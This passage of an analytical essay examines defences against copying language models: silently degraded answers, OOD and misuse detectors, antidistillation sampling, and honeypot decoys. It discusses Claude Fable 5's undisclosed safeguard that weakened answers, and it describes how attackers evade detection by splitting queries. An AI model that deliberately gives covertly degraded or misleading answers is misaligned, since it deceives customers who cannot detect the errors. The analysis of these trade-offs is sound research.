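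A provider could also compromise by publishing a general notice that suspicious queries may receive false answers, without marking which answers are false. This would help attackers much less than flagging each answer would. Research papers already describe these defences, and a defence that fails once attackers know it exists offers little protection anyway.

The effect on trust is harder to predict. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) found that explaining how an emotion-detection system worked made some users think it more accurate and others less. With Fable 5, the LessWrong post describes safety researchers who couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the hidden safeguard and were very reluctant to use the model. Their reluctance may have been reasonable even though the overall figure was only 0.03% of traffic, because Anthropic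 expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, roughly three in ten of their requests would have been affected. A general notice should therefore say which kinds of input are at risk, as well as how often requests are affected overall.

Customers also pay for the answers, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers complained of spending money on a model that didn't do what they expected. Anthropic's consumer terms may not warn customers about degraded answers. The clause quoted in the LessWrong post forbids them to develop competing products, including AI models, but does not mention degraded answers. The system card disclosed the practice on page 13 of 319, but the launch announcement left it out.

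A general notice would at least let customers ask for a review of their accounts. The provider could check who they are, look at a sample of their inputs and adjust the threshold for them, without revealing which queries it had flagged. It could also guarantee real answers for a small test set, so customers could evaluate the model properly. The test set would have to be very small or limited to verified customers, since a few hundred correct labels can be enough to copy a simple model.

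## Does the approach work for large language models?

The flower service can disguise a random answer because every answer it gives is one of seventeen names. A large language model writes free text, and a thief would easily spot a random string of words. The model's owner would instead have to send fluent, on-topic text that does little to improve the thief's copy.

OOD inputs are also much harder to define for a large language model. A kitchen is clearly OOD for a flower service, but customers ask a general chatbot about topics as different as kitchens and Old Norse grammar, and almost all of these questions are legitimate.

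Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a user who asks the same question twice expects different answers. Repeating a query therefore reveals much less than it would with a model that names flowers, which helps the provider.

A provider can shorten the answer or leave out the reasoning behind it. It can also alter the reasoning so that a copy trained on it learns badly, give a plausible wrong answer, or weaken the model that generates the answer. Several published defences make such changes for every customer and have no detector.

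### What the detectors look for

Most detectors for language models look for signs of misuse or copying rather than for OOD inputs. According to Anthropic's system card, the new classifiers in Claude Fable 5 respond to requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation and frontier AI development. A question about viruses may trigger one of them even though the training data contained plenty of biology. For these detectors, a false positive is a flagged request from someone who is neither misusing nor copying the model.

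Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, combine the two ideas by treating harmful prompts as OOD. They collected about 40,000 safe prompts and used three existing models to turn each one into a list of numbers. Their detector, T3, which is trained without harmful examples, measures how close a new prompt is to its nearest safe neighbours and flags it if the result is atypical.

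At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive texts in the OffensEval collection, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, while the best competing detector flagged 75.2%. Part of this advantage may come from the test data. The offensive texts are Twitter posts and the safe ones are instructions to a chatbot, so a detector could do well just by telling posts from instructions. The safe test prompts also came from the same sources as the reference collection, so few of them come from honest but unusual users. OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that safety filters often refuse, provides better evidence. T3 made 75% fewer wrong refusals on it than traditional methods did.

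Ganguly and colleagues count off-topic queries as OOD, as well as toxic and adversarial ones, so someone with a strange but innocent question could be flagged too. T3 only flags a prompt or stops the model mid-answer rather than sending a decoy, so the user can at least see that something happened.

### Nine ways to alter an answer

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine defences that change the text a service sends out. The original model, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang applied each defence to these answers and trained a copy on each altered set, starting from a smaller model of the same family.

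Three of the defences had another model paraphrase the answers, with increasing freedom. Three others replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, which the original model wrote on request. Two cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The last removed the step-by-step reasoning trace and left only the final answer. The table gives percentages for the strongest version of each kind. Some figures in the last column are calculated from the relative losses Jiang reports.

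| Defence | Copy's mathematics score | Copy's coding score | Service's own mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | about 72 |
| 30% of answers replaced with wrong ones | 66.6 | 93.9 | about 60 |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | about 68 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Only removing the reasoning made a large difference to the copy, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that code is different because a program already contains the logic of its solution, so a copy can learn from it without a separate explanation.

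Of these, replacing 30% of the answers is the most similar to sending everyone a random response. It lowered scores in mathematics by about 18 points for honest customers and about one point for the copy. Random labels had a similar effect in classification.

The coding result is less informative than it looks. The coding test has 164 problems, so the service should have given deliberately wrong programs for about 49 of them. Its own score fell by only about two problems, so most of the "wrong" programs must have passed the tests, either because they worked or because the tests missed their faults. The wrong programs in the copy's training data may have been just as harmless.

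The result for removed reasoning is also puzzling, because the service's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang describes the defence as deleting the reasoning from a finished answer, which should leave a correct final answer correct. The deletion may often have damaged the final answer too, or the test may have made the model answer without reasoning first. If the copy was trained on damaged answers, its drop to 31.4% is not due to the missing reasoning alone.

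The study covers one pair of related models and an attacker who doesn't filter the answers. The copy also started as a capable model, and no defence can remove the abilities it already had. With 500 mathematics problems, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

### Reasoning that teaches badly

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reasoning visible but changes how the model chooses its words. A language model writes one token at a time, picking each at random according to a set of probabilities. The method raises the probability of tokens that should make a copy trained on them worse.

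The provider doesn't have the thief's copy, so it uses a small proxy model in its place. It works out which change to the proxy's weights would make the proxy worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics, and saves a second version with a small step in that direction. For each possible token $x$, the service compares the two versions and samples from

$$P(x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right),\qquad \hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(x)-\log p_{\text{proxy}}(x)}{\epsilon}$$

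Here $p_T$ is the original model's probability, $\tau$ controls how random its choices are, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. If the worse version gives a token a higher probability than the normal proxy does, $\hat\Delta$ is positive, and training on that token should move a copy towards the worse version.

Suppose $\tau=1$ and the original model gives "so" 60%, "thus" 39% and an irrelevant word 1%. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for the other two, the probabilities become about 36%, 63% and 2%. Replacing "so" with "thus" doesn't harm an honest reader, and the irrelevant word remains unlikely. But when the model is unsure of a digit, the same adjustment can replace a correct one with a wrong one, and these errors lower the service's own accuracy.

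In tests on mathematics problems, the service could still get 70% right while a copy trained on its reasoning did worse than before training. Making the service's word choices more random had the same effect on the copy only when the service's own accuracy had fallen to 20%. The proxy and the copy came from different model families, so the provider doesn't need to know exactly which model the thief is training. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that, on school mathematics problems, a 20% drop in the service's accuracy came with a drop of about 40% in the copy's.

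That is a much better trade-off than replacing 30% of the answers, but the loss affects every customer. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) think that even a 10% relative loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. A provider could instead use the method only on flagged accounts, which would make it the closest counterpart to D-ADD's random labels.

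Javaheri and colleagues also found that the protection may not last. Developers often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. The researchers trained three copies on reasoning from a service that the defence had made 10%, 30% or 86% less accurate. Before reinforcement learning, all three were worse than a copy trained on unaltered reasoning. Afterwards, the 10% and 30% copies had almost caught up with it, and they did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the 86% copy, whose source was nearly useless, stayed behind.

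The copies in this test were very small. Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs problems with checkable answers, so it might repair much less of the damage to a copy's legal or medical advice. But a thief who wants mathematics or coding ability can use such problems, so tests that stop after distillation probably overstate the protection.

Showing users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text has a similar weakness. Javaheri and colleagues report that summaries and final answers can be used to produce useful training material, and that after reinforcement learning this material helped about as much as the full reasoning.

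Thieves and honest readers may also notice that a paragraph has been altered, whereas a random flower name looks exactly like a real answer. According to *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), making reasoning harder to learn from often makes the language noticeably less natural. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to make the changes harder to detect.

### Decoys made of true facts

*Let Them Steal* describes Knowledge Trap, a honeypot (a decoy meant to keep an attacker busy) that sends no false answers. It targets attackers whose programs pick topics out of each answer to use in the next queries.

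For each field, such as medicine, the provider prepares 1,500 true but nearly useless entries, for example on the ancient theory of the four humours. The service then works as follows:

1. It gives each query a suspicion score, which rises with the length of the question, with words such as "define" and "explain", and with the number of queries in the session.
2. If the score passes the threshold, it sends the normal answer and adds a remark that mentions one of the decoy topics.
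3. If the attacker's program asks about that topic, the service returns the prepared entry, which mentions other decoy topics.
4. The program follows these in turn and uses up its queries on old medical theories.

With 500 queries, the copy's average agreement with the original on test questions fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. The effect is modest, but a false positive does very little harm. For example, a medical student who triggers the detector still gets the correct answer, along with an odd remark about the humours.

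The detector flagged none of 8,242 legitimate queries at the chosen threshold and 4.2% at a lower one. These queries were questions from standard tests, which may not resemble the queries of heavy users, such as a student revising for an exam who sends long requests for definitions all evening. A separate check on heavy users found that 95% of their scores were at or below 0.57, close to the threshold of 0.6.

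Attackers can avoid most of the defence's effect by splitting their queries across sessions. When they spread 500 medical queries over twenty sessions, the defence reduced agreement by only 1.1 points, compared with 8.2 without the split. It also did little against attackers who had fixed their questions in advance. Real campaigns can involve millions of queries, and at that scale an attacker would soon use up 1,500 decoys.

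A provider could use decoys against suspected misuse as well as copying. A footnote in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises the possibility that, in cybersecurity, the model could pretend to search a system for weaknesses and report only trivial ones, or none. An attacker would struggle to tell this from an honest failure, but so would a company checking its own software, which might then release a program with a serious flaw. Fable 5 instead openly switches to a weaker model for cybersecurity requests.

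### Copying campaigns among ordinary traffic

Information about the scale of real campaigns comes mainly from the companies that say they were targets. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax.

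These are Anthropic's own claims, and it published no data that would let outsiders check them. It says it used internet addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from other firms to identify the companies with high confidence. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in how readers see the threat. Javaheri and colleagues note that similar allegations against DeepSeek in 2025 met with a rebuttal and later resurfaced.

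If the figures are right, the average account sent only about 670 requests. Anthropic says the copiers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Suppose nine in ten requests on such an account come from ordinary customers. A window of 32 requests, like D-ADD's, would then contain about three from the copier. If the service flagged the account and degraded every answer to it, ordinary customers would receive nine in ten of the bad answers.

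Single requests are also hard to judge. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might also send. Anthropic says it recognises copying when variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Each prompt is normal and only the overall pattern is unusual, so Ganguly and colleagues' argument that adversarial prompts have to depart from natural language doesn't seem to apply here.

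Later reports describe similar campaigns. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began by early July and aimed to extract its models' hidden reasoning. These are also the companies' own accounts.

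### What companies say about degraded answers

In its February post, Anthropic lists better detection, information sharing with other companies and stricter checks on new accounts as countermeasures. It also says it is developing safeguards to "reduce the efficacy of model outputs for illicit distillation" without making the service worse for legitimate customers. That could mean degraded answers or altered reasoning, but Anthropic doesn't explain the method or say whether users would know.

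The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) describes only one protective practice, hiding a model's full reasoning from users, and doesn't mention degraded answers. It warns that every copying method it lists also has harmless uses. People have many ordinary reasons to ask a model to grade answers or criticise an argument.

The clearest disclosed case of silent degradation is Fable 5's original safeguard, which weakened the model's help with frontier AI development. Techzine's claim that the model is also secretly unhelpful in response to distillation attempts conflicts with the original system card and probably confuses two safeguards.

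The original system card, as Willison quotes it, lists three ways Anthropic could weaken the model's answers: modifying the user's prompt, adding a small set of extra trained weights, or using "steering vectors", which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. With all three, the model still writes fluent answers, which avoids the problem that random text would be obvious. The damage is also hard to predict, because a weakened model may still answer many questions correctly.

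### Why a false positive costs more

Unlike a random flower name, a deliberately wrong paragraph is almost never right by chance, and its error is harder to find. Someone who doubts "snowdrop" can look up a picture of one. A nurse who asks whether a patient can take two medicines together may read that there is no known interaction, and nothing in that sentence shows whether it is true. She would have to check another source, which she probably asked the model to avoid doing.

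Jiang's experiment suggests that fluent errors can pass a casual check. When the service replaced 30% of its answers with deliberately wrong ones, the average mark a language model gave its open-ended conversations fell only from 8.44 to about 8.05 out of 10. The grader was a small model, though, and many open-ended questions have no single right answer, so a doctor or programmer might have noticed more of the errors.

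In programming, one bad answer can spoil a lot of later work. A function that rounds amounts incorrectly may pass a few simple tests, and other code will then depend on it. Many customers also use language models as agents that carry out long tasks through a series of requests. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of requests independently and a task takes 200 of them, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one degraded answer. Openly refusing the same requests would interrupt just as many tasks, but the programmer would know which step to redo.
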